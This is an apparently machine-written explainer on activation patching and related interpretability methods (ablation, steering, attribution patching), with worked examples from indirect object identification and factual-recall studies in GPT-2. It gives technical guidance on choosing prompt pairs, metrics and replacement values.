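# Activation patching and the intervention methods built from it: ablation, steering and attribution patching

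## Transformer activations and what it means to change one

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the one from the same place in a run on a different input, continues the computation, and looks at how the output changes. Researchers use it mostly on language models, to trace a recalled fact or a biased pronoun back to particular components. Ablation, steering, attribution patching and several other techniques differ from it in one or two ways. All of them work on the internal values of a transformer, the design behind most current language models.

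### The forward pass

A language model reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. One complete run from input to scores is called a forward pass. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the forward pass as a long series of additions.

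The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the opening contents of the residual stream, which holds one running vector per token position. Then come the layers, stacked one after another, each with two blocks: attention first, then a small feedforward network that most papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the running vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

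- stream after attention = stream before + outputs of all the attention heads in the layer
- stream after MLP = stream after attention + output of the MLP

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the positions' "value" vectors, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons.

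After the last layer, one more matrix converts the running vector at the final position into logits, the raw scores for each vocabulary token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each block, a step called layer normalization.)

An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the model computes for a given input. Its location, called a site, is specified by a layer, a component and a token position.

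A change at one site can affect only what is computed from it later. Heads in these models attend only to the current and earlier positions, so a change to the residual stream at position 7 after layer 5 can affect only layers 6 and up, at positions 7 and later. Since the final vector is a sum, each component's direct contribution to a logit is easy to compute, but subtracting it usually doesn't give the logit the model would produce without that component. Suppose a head in an early layer contributes +4 to a logit and everything else contributes −1, for a total of 3. Without the head, the logit would not necessarily be −1, because later heads and MLPs take that head's output as part of their input, and their contributions shift when it changes. Finding the new total requires making the change and running the remaining layers again.

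### Setting a value and reading a value

That operation is an intervention in the sense used by statisticians and philosophers of causation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines interventions for any system in which a rule computes each variable from the others. The experimenter replaces one variable's rule with a constant and keeps every other rule. Variables that depend on the changed one are recomputed, and those computed before it stay the same. This is usually written do(z = h), which means that z is set to h regardless of the input.

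*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. On the input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. We might suspect that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores the sum at a location L. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy the value at L, write it into L during the run on (1, 2, 3), and let the network finish. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

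An output of 9 would instead fit an L that held only the first number, or only the second. An output of 15 would mean L held the whole sum and the output depended on nothing else. If the output stayed at 6, the network would not be using what L held, at least for this pair of inputs. A single pair proves little, because the hypothesis requires the right answer for every pair. With digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million pairs.

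The older way of studying activations was to read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input (such as the tense of a verb) from the activations at some site. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that site, but not that the model uses it. The extreme case is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Its value may track the tense of the verb perfectly, so a probe can predict the tense from it, but overwriting the neuron can never change the output. Likewise, in the adding network, a probe might recover the sum of the first two numbers from L even if overwriting L never changed the output.

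An experiment by Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. They fine-tuned BERT, an earlier transformer in which each token can draw on the tokens before and after it, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance", so a simple algorithm can solve the task by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". They wanted to know whether BERT stored the word relation somewhere and used it. Probes recovered the relation with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 sites they considered (12 layers at three token positions).

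They then tried swapping activations at all 36 sites, picked the most promising site, and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples in a dataset of 2,678. They searched for groups of examples within which every swap changed the output, or left it alone, exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. Chance is very unlikely to explain these sizes, since with random effects the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be under one in a hundred million. Even the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples. However, the search was greedy and could have missed bigger groups, and the relation may be at different sites for different sentences, so the result doesn't rule out a wider match. The probe results, by contrast, had been nearly the same at almost every site, and couldn't have distinguished a site that BERT uses from one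 it doesn't use.

Intervening on a network is much easier than intervening on most things scientists study, because the experimenter can read every variable and set it to any value. As Geiger and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper, this avoids the usual problem of unobserved causes. The hard part is choosing, from the very many possible interventions, those whose results a person could understand.

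### Metric, gradient, curvature, circuit

The metric, M, is a single number computed from the model's output to measure how much a patch changes it. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Writing the output of one MLP from the Paris run (the source run) into the Rome run (the receiving run) flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Suppose the logits in the Rome run are 14 for "Italy" and 11 for "France" before the patch, and 12 and 13 after it. If M is the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token, it falls from 3 to −1. The effect of the patch, Δ, is the metric after the patch minus the metric before it, which is −4 here.

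The measure is a difference between two logits because a single logit has no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3 means "Italy" is about 20 times as probable as "France".

The gradient of the metric M with respect to an activation is the rate at which M changes as that activation moves slightly. If a single neuron has activation a and M = 2 + a², then at a = 1 the metric is 3 and the gradient is 2, so raising a by 0.01 raises M by about 0.02. If a patch changes a from 1 to 1.5, the patch difference δ, which is the replacement value minus the original value, is 0.5. The predicted effect is the gradient times the patch difference, 2 × 0.5 = 1. Rerunning the computation gives M = 4.25, so the actual effect is 1.25.

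The missing 0.25 comes from curvature, the second derivative of the metric, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. In this example the curvature is 2, so the gradient rises from 2 to 3 as the activation goes from 1 to 1.5. Half the curvature times the square of the patch difference is ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25. If the curvature had been zero all along the way, the prediction would have been perfect. A real activation is often a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in which case the gradient has one entry per number and the curvature has one entry per pair of numbers, but the logic is the same. An intervention is exact if its effect comes from rerunning the network after the edit, as the 1.25 does. "Exact" describes only how the effect was obtained, and the edit may still have been a poor choice.

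A circuit is a subset of the model's components, together with the connections between them, that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the claim might be that 10 of the 144 heads, connected in a certain way, complete "Rome is in". An experimenter can test the claim by knocking out all the connections outside the circuit. The behaviour should survive, according to the criterion Geiger and colleagues gave in 2025.

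### Where the method came from, and its names

Researchers intervened on activations before the term "activation patching" came into use. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the first hints of the approach to 2017 and 2018, when researchers forced neurons on or off in image generators and used the gradients of a probe to edit a network's activations. It credits work from 2020 with making the approach popular. That year, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. This framework measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. The standard example is a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, which also acts on the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease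 and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

In their version, the input text plays the role of the drug, and a neuron or an attention head plays the role of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 (OpenAI's language model of 2019) made "he" about 0.14 times as probable as "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. This corresponds to a rise of about 4.5 in the logit difference between "he" and "she". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component to the value it takes when the word is "man". This is an activation patch. A drug trial can't do the equivalent directly, because it would have to keep a patient off the drug while giving him exactly the aspirin he would have taken on it. In a second set of tests, on sentences where a pronoun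 could refer to either of two people, a few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had much larger indirect effects than the rest.

The preprint of that work, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), dates from April 2020, the same month as the BERT study with its seven million swaps. Geiger and colleagues called their swap an interchange intervention, and the 2021 paper with the adding network built a general method on it. A third name, causal tracing, comes from Meng and colleagues' work on where GPT models store facts, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes causal tracing as adding noise to the tokens that name a fact's subject, then restoring one activation from the run without noise and checking the probability of the right answer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) says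 this is essentially causal mediation analysis on a transformer's internal states, and Ferrando and colleagues list all three names as alternatives for activation patching.

The same operation has several names partly because researchers used it to answer different questions. Vig's group wanted to know how much of an effect flows through a component, and measured a ratio of probabilities. Geiger's group checked whether the network's answers matched an algorithm they had in mind, and Meng's group was looking for a location in the network. All three write into the network in the same way, but they choose the two runs differently and measure different things at the end.

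The term "activation patching" has also broadened. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, complain that inconsistent usage makes it unclear which technique an author means. Some authors keep the term for values taken from a run on another input. Others also count ablations, where the replacement may be zero or an average over many inputs, and at least one group includes arbitrary transformations of an activation, which are closer to steering. Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors, and "interchange intervention" only when a variable takes the value it would have had under another input. Every interchange intervention on a hidden vector would then be an activation patch, but setting the same vector to zero would be a patch without being an interchange.

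The proposal is tidy, but it gives the better-known term to the broader meaning. The narrow sense of activation patching, copying a value from a source run into a receiving run, has the advantage of separating operations with different consequences. A copied activation is one the model produces on some real input, whereas an average of many activations, or an activation with a steering vector added, may be one the model never produces.

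## How to run an activation patch

An activation patch takes three forward passes: the source run, the receiving run without the patch as a baseline, and the receiving run with the patch. The code is short, but the results depend heavily on the choice of prompts, site and metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, where they repeated well-known experiments with different choices and identified different components.

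### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence on these choices comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). The subject, John, appears twice, at positions called S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names. Their main metric was the logit difference between the IO name and the subject name.

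Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the IO name above the subject name 99.3% of the time. The IO name's probability averaged only 49%, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to words that are neither name. This probably also explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the task, since the IO name is less likely to rank above every other word in the vocabulary than above the subject name alone.

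A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced something like this rule to 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads act at S2, attend back to S1, and write the position of the earlier "John" into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads at the last token read this position from S2 and change the queries of the name-mover heads, so that those attend less to John. The name movers, also at the last token, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. Two negative name movers lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these limit the model's loss when it would otherwise assign high probability to a wrong name.

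Three other tasks come up often. In factual completion, the model has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the greater-than task, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), it has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. In subject-verb agreement, it has to produce a verb that matches the subject in number. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) analysed this last task with causal mediation.

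### From two prompts to one number

The two prompts should differ in one respect and line up token by token. If the source prompt is the Mary and John sentence above, the receiving prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One token has changed, and the right answer is now "John".

Token alignment matters because the patch copies activations between matching positions. If one name took two tokens and the other took one, every later activation would be copied one position off. Researchers therefore restrict the vocabulary to keep prompts aligned. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in both singular and plural. For the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda kept only years that the tokenizer splits into two pairs of digits.

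The model also has to show the behaviour being studied. For their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda discarded the prompts that the model got wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) lists the permitted answers in the prompt, to keep the model from continuing both prompts in a pair with the same filler word. Its pairs begin "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", and both continue with the same instruction to answer with one of a handful of countries or "unknown".

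Next, the experimenter runs the source prompt, caches the activations, and picks a site. The coarsest choice is the whole residual stream at one layer and position. Finer choices are the output of one MLP or attention head, or a single neuron. Within a head, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, distinguish three patches: replacing the output changes what the head adds to the stream, replacing the query changes which positions get the most weight, and replacing the keys and values changes the material the head weights and copies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with coarse patches and refining only where they have an effect.

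Experimenters usually do the overwrite with a hook, a function that runs when the forward pass reaches the chosen site and returns the cached value instead of the one just computed. After the run, they subtract the baseline metric from the new one to get the effect Δ.

Suppose the metric is logit(Mary) minus logit(John), with values of 3.5 in the source run and −3.5 in the receiving run. A patch that brings the receiving run to −1.4 has an effect of 2.1. Effects in logits are hard to compare across prompts, because some prompts have a wider gap between the two runs, so most papers divide by the gap:

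R = (M after the patch − M in the receiving run) / (M in the source run − M in the receiving run)

Here R = 2.1 / 7 = 0.3. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the output, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source run's value. Zhang and Nanda used this normalisation for logit differences, and *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) uses the same formula. R can also be negative or greater than 1, and clipping these values loses information. The negative name movers, for example, should get a negative R.

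Dividing by the gap gives misleading values when the gap is small. If the two runs differ by 0.01 and a patch moves the metric by 0.1, R is 10, and one such pair can dominate an average over fifty pairs. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches a model that reads values off bar charts, leaves R unclipped and reports that no pair had a gap below 10⁻⁶. This rules out division by zero but not a gap of 0.01. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in a metric that Stolfo and colleagues had used to study arithmetic. The metric divided by the probability of the right answer in the receiving run, which was usually tiny, so it produced an extremely pronounced peak at certain layers.

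Answers longer than one token need a different metric. The chart-reading paper feeds the model each of two candidate answers token by token, sums the log-probabilities for each answer, and takes the difference between the sums. Scoring only the first token would not distinguish 120 from 150 in a model that starts both with the token "1".

These steps give one number for one site and one pair of prompts. A sweep repeats them for every site of interest and usually produces a heatmap of layers against heads or positions. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) correlates such heatmaps across several languages to test whether the same heads handle subject-verb agreement in each. Sweeps take a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, so a single map takes 72,000 patched runs, and more if it is split by token position. Because effects vary from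 pair to pair, the averages need error bars. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gets 95% intervals by resampling its source prompts 1,000 times.

### Restoring and disrupting

A patch can run in either direction. A restoring patch copies activations from an intact run, in which the model shows the behaviour, into a run on an altered prompt, in which it doesn't. The experimenter looks for activations that bring the behaviour back. A disrupting patch copies activations from the altered run into the intact one, and the experimenter looks for those that break the behaviour. Many papers call these denoising and noising, even when no noise is involved.

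With a symmetric pair, such as the two sentences about Mary and John, patching in either direction is the same experiment with the names exchanged. The two directions are different experiments when the altered prompt removes the behaviour altogether, as "Alice and Bob … Charlie" does by having no repeated name.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose two components produce the numbers a and b, and the metric is M = 4·tanh(a + b). The tanh function is steep near zero and flattens as it approaches 1, so M can never exceed 4. In the intact run, a = b = 2, so M = 4·tanh(4) ≈ 4.00. In the altered run, a = b = 0, so M = 0.

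We restore a by copying its value of 2 into the altered run and leaving b at 0. M rises from 0 to 4·tanh(2) = 3.86, or 96% of the gap. We disrupt a by setting it to 0 in the intact run and leaving b at 2. M falls by only 0.14, to 3.86. Component a therefore accounts for nearly all of the behaviour when we measure it by restoring, but almost none when we measure it by disrupting. Component b gives the same numbers, so the two restoring effects add up to 7.71, almost twice the gap.

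This model behaves roughly like "A or B", since either component is nearly enough alone. Changing the formula and keeping the values 2 and 0 gives other cases:

| How the components combine | Metric | M, altered run | M, intact run | Effect of restoring a alone | Effect of disrupting a alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roughly "A or B" | 4·tanh(a + b) | 0 | 4.00 | +3.86 | −0.14 |
| "A and B" | a·b | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
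| plain sum | a + b | 0 | 4 | +2 | −2 |

Under "A and B", restoring a has no effect because b is still 0, but disrupting a reduces the output to 0. The two directions agree only in the plain sum.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while disrupting it tests whether it is necessary. Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Starting from a prompt of random words, restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behaviour. Disrupting shows that the behaviour depends on the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

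Restoring the neuron works because its saved value contains the result of everything before it. A successful restoration at a late site therefore means that the earlier sites' contributions pass through that site, not that they are irrelevant.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the mismatch between directions to classify connections. They search for a circuit once by disrupting and once by restoring. They label connections that only the disrupting search finds as "and", those that only the restoring search finds as "or", and those that both find as sums. The two searches must be equally strict, because one with a lower threshold will pick up plain sums that the other misses, and these will be mislabelled as "and" or "or". With that caveat, they report that "or" connections mostly join several backup paths for the same function,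 and "and" connections mostly join different functions that the behaviour needs together.

Most circuit searches use disruption, so they tend to miss redundant components. The omission is easy to overlook because a circuit with only one branch of an "or" still reproduces the behaviour. Unlike these gates, real components can also change roles. Some heads in GPT-2 small become name movers only when an experimenter knocks out the usual ones, which makes the usual ones look less necessary than they are.

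Patching several sites at once can reveal interactions that single patches miss. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the results with the summed effects of patching the same layers one by one. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. An "and" would produce a joint effect above the sum, whereas the tanh model gives a joint effect of 4.00, below the sum of 7.71. Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or patching the whole window may stop altered information from re-entering between the patched layers. Under either explanation, the peak is an effect of the whole window and can't be credited to its middle layer.

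### Choosing the prompt pair

A patch can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation would find components that register the language. A pair that differs only in saying "in the city of" or "in the country of" finds components that select which fact about the Colosseum to recall. All of these components may be active on the original prompt, but each pair misses most of them.

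They work through the options for IOI as well. With "John and Mary … John" as the original, where the answer is "Mary", the alternatives include:

| Altered prompt | What changes | What the patch traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, and where it stands | the name and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, while its place stays the same | the name of the indirect object without its position |
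| Alice and Bob … Alice | the names, with the same pattern of repetition | where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Alice | no name repeats any more | how the model registers that a name is a duplicate |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all names, and no repetition | all the components that matter for the task |

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads patching identifies. When they changed S2 to the other name and restored one head at a time, they found no more than one of the three name movers with any metric, but they found three of the four S-inhibition heads with the logit difference. When they instead replaced S1 and the indirect object with random names, they found all three name movers and both negative name movers with the logit difference, but no S-inhibition heads.

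The difference between the prompts probably explains this. After the change to S2, "Mary" is still in the sentence, so restoring the S-inhibition heads can direct the name movers back to it. If "Mary" has been replaced with "Bob", correcting where the name movers attend only makes them copy "Bob", which doesn't change the logits of Mary and John. Testing only one of these pairs would have missed half of the mechanism.

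Another way to alter a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, as in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. This method needs no matching prompt, but it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping the tokens for similar ones. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring windows of five MLP layers at the subject's last token peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost vanished with token swaps. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token swaps.

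This doesn't by itself show which result is right. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the difference went the other way, with peaks up to four times as sharp for token swaps. The better evidence against noise comes from IOI, where the mechanism is known. In intact runs, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. A token swap keeps this pattern and exchanges the names. Noise splits the attention between the indirect object (0.26) and S1 (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovers the full logit difference after a swap (R = 1.04) but less than half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise seems to have damaged more than the information it was meant to remove. Noise also made one early duplicate-token head look harmful, although other evidence shows that the head helps. On the greater-than task, noise and token swaps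 picked out mostly different heads, and the ones from token swaps agreed better with earlier work.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token swaps wherever a suitable pair exists. Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that researchers had largely stopped using noise. They added that noise can also be too weak, since the model can still recover the right answer at slightly lower noise levels than Meng and colleagues used.

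How different the prompts should be depends on the stage of the work. To find components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a narrow change, so that each effect has few possible explanations. To test a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, disrupting all the components outside it at once, and checking that the behaviour remains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on finding circuits that used this kind of test. The organisers fixed the altered prompt for every test item, because otherwise two teams could get different scores for the same circuit.

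Even a thorough set of pairs gives little evidence about other kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". None of the original prompts could have revealed this behavior.

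### Choosing the metric

Measuring probability can hide components that lower it, because probability can't fall below zero. In the S2 experiment, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of the negative name movers scored −0.022 and went undetected, although the logit difference and another metric both detected it. When the altered prompt contained three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head was detected.

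Probability also changes by different amounts for the same change in a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of the stream, so a component's contribution is more stable when measured in logits. Measuring in probability overstates the contribution of components that act where the curve of probability against logit is steep.

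The choice of metric can change conclusions about location. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect of patching at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Meng and colleagues had used probability when they proposed that the model retrieves the fact at the last subject token. The evidence for that token is much weaker with logit difference.

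Log-probability avoids some of these problems, but it stops rising once the right answer is nearly certain. It also can't distinguish a component that raises "Mary" from one that raises every name. The logit difference cancels out anything that moves both names equally. Accuracy and rank are worse for exploration because they change only when an answer crosses a threshold. If five heads each contribute a fifth of what is needed for the right answer, and the experimenter restores them one at a time, accuracy may rise only when the last is restored, making that head look responsible for the whole effect.

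The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch only damages the model. Suppose a symmetric pair has a metric of 3 in the source run and −3 in the receiving run. A patch that damaged the model so badly that all logits became equal would bring the metric to 0, for an R of 0.5, without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately. A real restoration should raise the logit for "Mary", while damage may only lower the one for "John".

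Some questions need other metrics. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's whole output and penalises change in any direction, including changes unrelated to the task. An experimenter can also use an internal quantity as the metric, such as a name mover's attention to the indirect object, to find the heads that control that quantity. Metrics take almost no compute once the forward pass is done, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest recording several and trusting the logit difference most when their results conflict.

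### Checking that the patch does what it should

Bugs in patching code are easy to miss because a hook on the wrong layer or an off-by-one index still produces a heatmap, often a plausible one. Several checks have known correct results and can reveal these bugs.

The simplest check is to patch a run with its own activations, which must change nothing. Khan and colleagues report a difference of exactly 0.0 for this test. Their experiments use Laya, a model that picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. They had rewritten its attention code to make interventions possible, and the first test can't show whether the rewrite itself changed the model. So they also compared the rewritten model with the original on 48 inputs without any patch. The logits differed by at most 0.00006, and both versions chose the same answer every time.

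Other checks follow from how a transformer computes. Replacing the residual stream at every position after some layer should reproduce the source run's output, so R should be 1. In a model that attends only backwards, the two runs are identical at every position before the first token that differs, so patches there should have no effect. After the last layer, only the final position is used for the prediction, so patching any other position should have no effect. A nonzero effect in either of the last two cases means the tokens are misaligned or the hook is in the wrong place. Tiny differences from rounding are normal, especially at low numerical precision.

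A sweep over hundreds of sites will also produce some large effects by chance. Khan and colleagues ranked the components on two sets of answer options and tested them on two others, so that components ranked highly by luck would fail the test. They had also written down their predictions. They expected the model to read the options' names in the first third of its layers, but found that it did so in layers 14 to 17 of 28. Without the written prediction, a heatmap peak at layer 15 would have been easy to explain afterwards. Of the 12 predictions they could score, 9 were wrong.

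### Writing the patch as a difference

Replacing an activation is the same as adding the right amount to it. If the receiving run has the value a, the patched value is a + δ, with δ = a_source − a, and the effect is Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a). In the tanh model the restoring patch has a = 0 and δ = 2. Each of the methods in the table changes one part of this formula:

| Change | What it does to the formula | Resulting method | Type of result |
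|---|---|---|---|
| replacement value | δ = r − a, where r is zero, an average, or the value on a randomly drawn input | zero, mean or resample ablation | different intervention, measured exactly |
| target | only part of δ enters the run, or δ reaches only one later component | subspace patching, path patching | different intervention, measured exactly |
| addition | a + v, where v is a fixed vector that doesn't depend on a | steering | different intervention, measured exactly |
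| repetition | a + v again at every token the model generates | per-step steering | different intervention, measured exactly |
| gradient estimate | a and δ stay the same, and Δ ≈ gradient × δ | attribution patching | estimate of the same intervention |

Replacement and steering are easy to confuse because both add some δ to a. In a replacement, δ depends on a and cancels it out. If the source value is 2, the site ends up at 2 whether it started at 0 or 1. If the experimenter instead adds a fixed 2, the site ends up at 2 or 3. Replacement therefore erases what the receiving run had computed at the site, while steering keeps it. Method names don't always follow this distinction. *PatchBench* (2026) evaluates four "activation patching methods", two of which are called AlphaSteer and AdaSteer.

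An experimenter can also combine these changes, for instance by using a gradient to estimate the effect of a mean ablation. If the resulting score differs from that of an ordinary activation patch, either change could be responsible. Running the mean ablation itself shows which, because it still replaces the activation with its mean but measures the effect directly.

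## Choosing the replacement value

Activation patching requires a second prompt that lines up with the first token by token, and for many questions there isn't one. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" after "is", where the extra word breaks the alignment. An experimenter may also want to know whether the model needs a component at all, but a patch from a matched prompt only tests how the component responds to one particular change.

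Ablation methods replace the activation with a value that doesn't require a matched prompt. Only r changes in the formula δ = r − a. In the table, a(X′) is the activation at the same site on another input X′, and E is the average over such inputs.

| Method | Replacement value r | What it removes | Extra cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation patching | a on a matched prompt | whatever differs between the two prompts | one source run per prompt | tracing one chosen difference |
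| zero ablation | 0 | everything the component writes | none | a quick first pass, or deciding whether to delete a component |
| mean ablation | E[a(X′)] | the deviation from the average | one pass over a reference set | testing a circuit on prompts of one kind |
| noise | a + ε, with random ε | part of the information, depending on the strength | several draws per prompt | inputs with no matched prompt and no sensible average |
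| resample ablation | a(X′) for random X′, averaging the effects | the link between the component and its input | one patched run per draw | testing a claim that a component's value doesn't matter |
| optimal ablation | the constant a* with the lowest loss | the link between the component and its input, with the least side damage | training a* for each component | measuring how much the model depends on the information |

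Li and Janson call an ablation "total" if the replacement value r is independent of the input in the receiving run. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Adding noise is partial, because a + ε still depends on a. Activation patching is also partial, because the matched prompt shares most of its tokens with the original.

### Zero ablation and noise

Zero ablation requires the least computation of these methods, because each head takes one evaluation and nothing has to be computed beforehand. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little.

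Later layers learned to work with a component present, so setting its output to zero can disrupt them, even though zero seems like a natural choice because it adds nothing to the residual stream. Suppose a head writes the same vector on every input. It carries no information about the input, but zeroing it could do a lot of damage because the rest of the network relies on that vector. Mean ablation would have no effect, since the head's mean output is the same vector. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies heads that emerge when a model gets extra training for reasoning, splits a head's output into its average and a deviation from that average. In this decomposition, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

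Zeroing a head is also easy to get wrong. Each head produces a short vector. The model joins the vectors of all the heads in the layer and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which spreads each head's output across the full width of the stream. Zeroing a head's slice before this multiplication removes the head, but zeroing the same slice afterwards removes a little of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two versions on a copying task and finds almost no correlation (0.057) between the two sets of head effects, and no overlap between the five most important heads in each. The correct version, scored by log-probability, ranked 144 heads in nearly the same order on two separate sets of prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974), so zero ablation can at least be reproducible.

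The first token position also needs care. Li and Janson put the same padding token there in every prompt and leave its activations unchanged when they zero a component. They regard this position as part of the architecture because heads often attend to it when nothing else in the sentence stands out.

Causal tracing adds noise to the activation at a site. If the network after the site were linear, noise with an average of zero would have no average effect on the metric, however strongly the output depended on the site, because the increases and decreases would cancel. Any average effect therefore comes from the nonlinear parts of the network. This is another reason to be careful about treating the effect as a measure of importance, besides the damage to attention patterns that Zhang and Nanda found.

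### The average depends on the reference set

Mean ablation removes only what varies within the reference set. Suppose a head writes 5 whenever a name should come next and 0 otherwise. If the reference set contains only IOI prompts, the average at the last token is 5 and the ablation changes nothing. If the reference set is ordinary text in which a name comes next 2% of the time, the average is 0.1 and the ablation removes nearly all of the head's output. The same head therefore looks irrelevant with the first reference set and important with the second.

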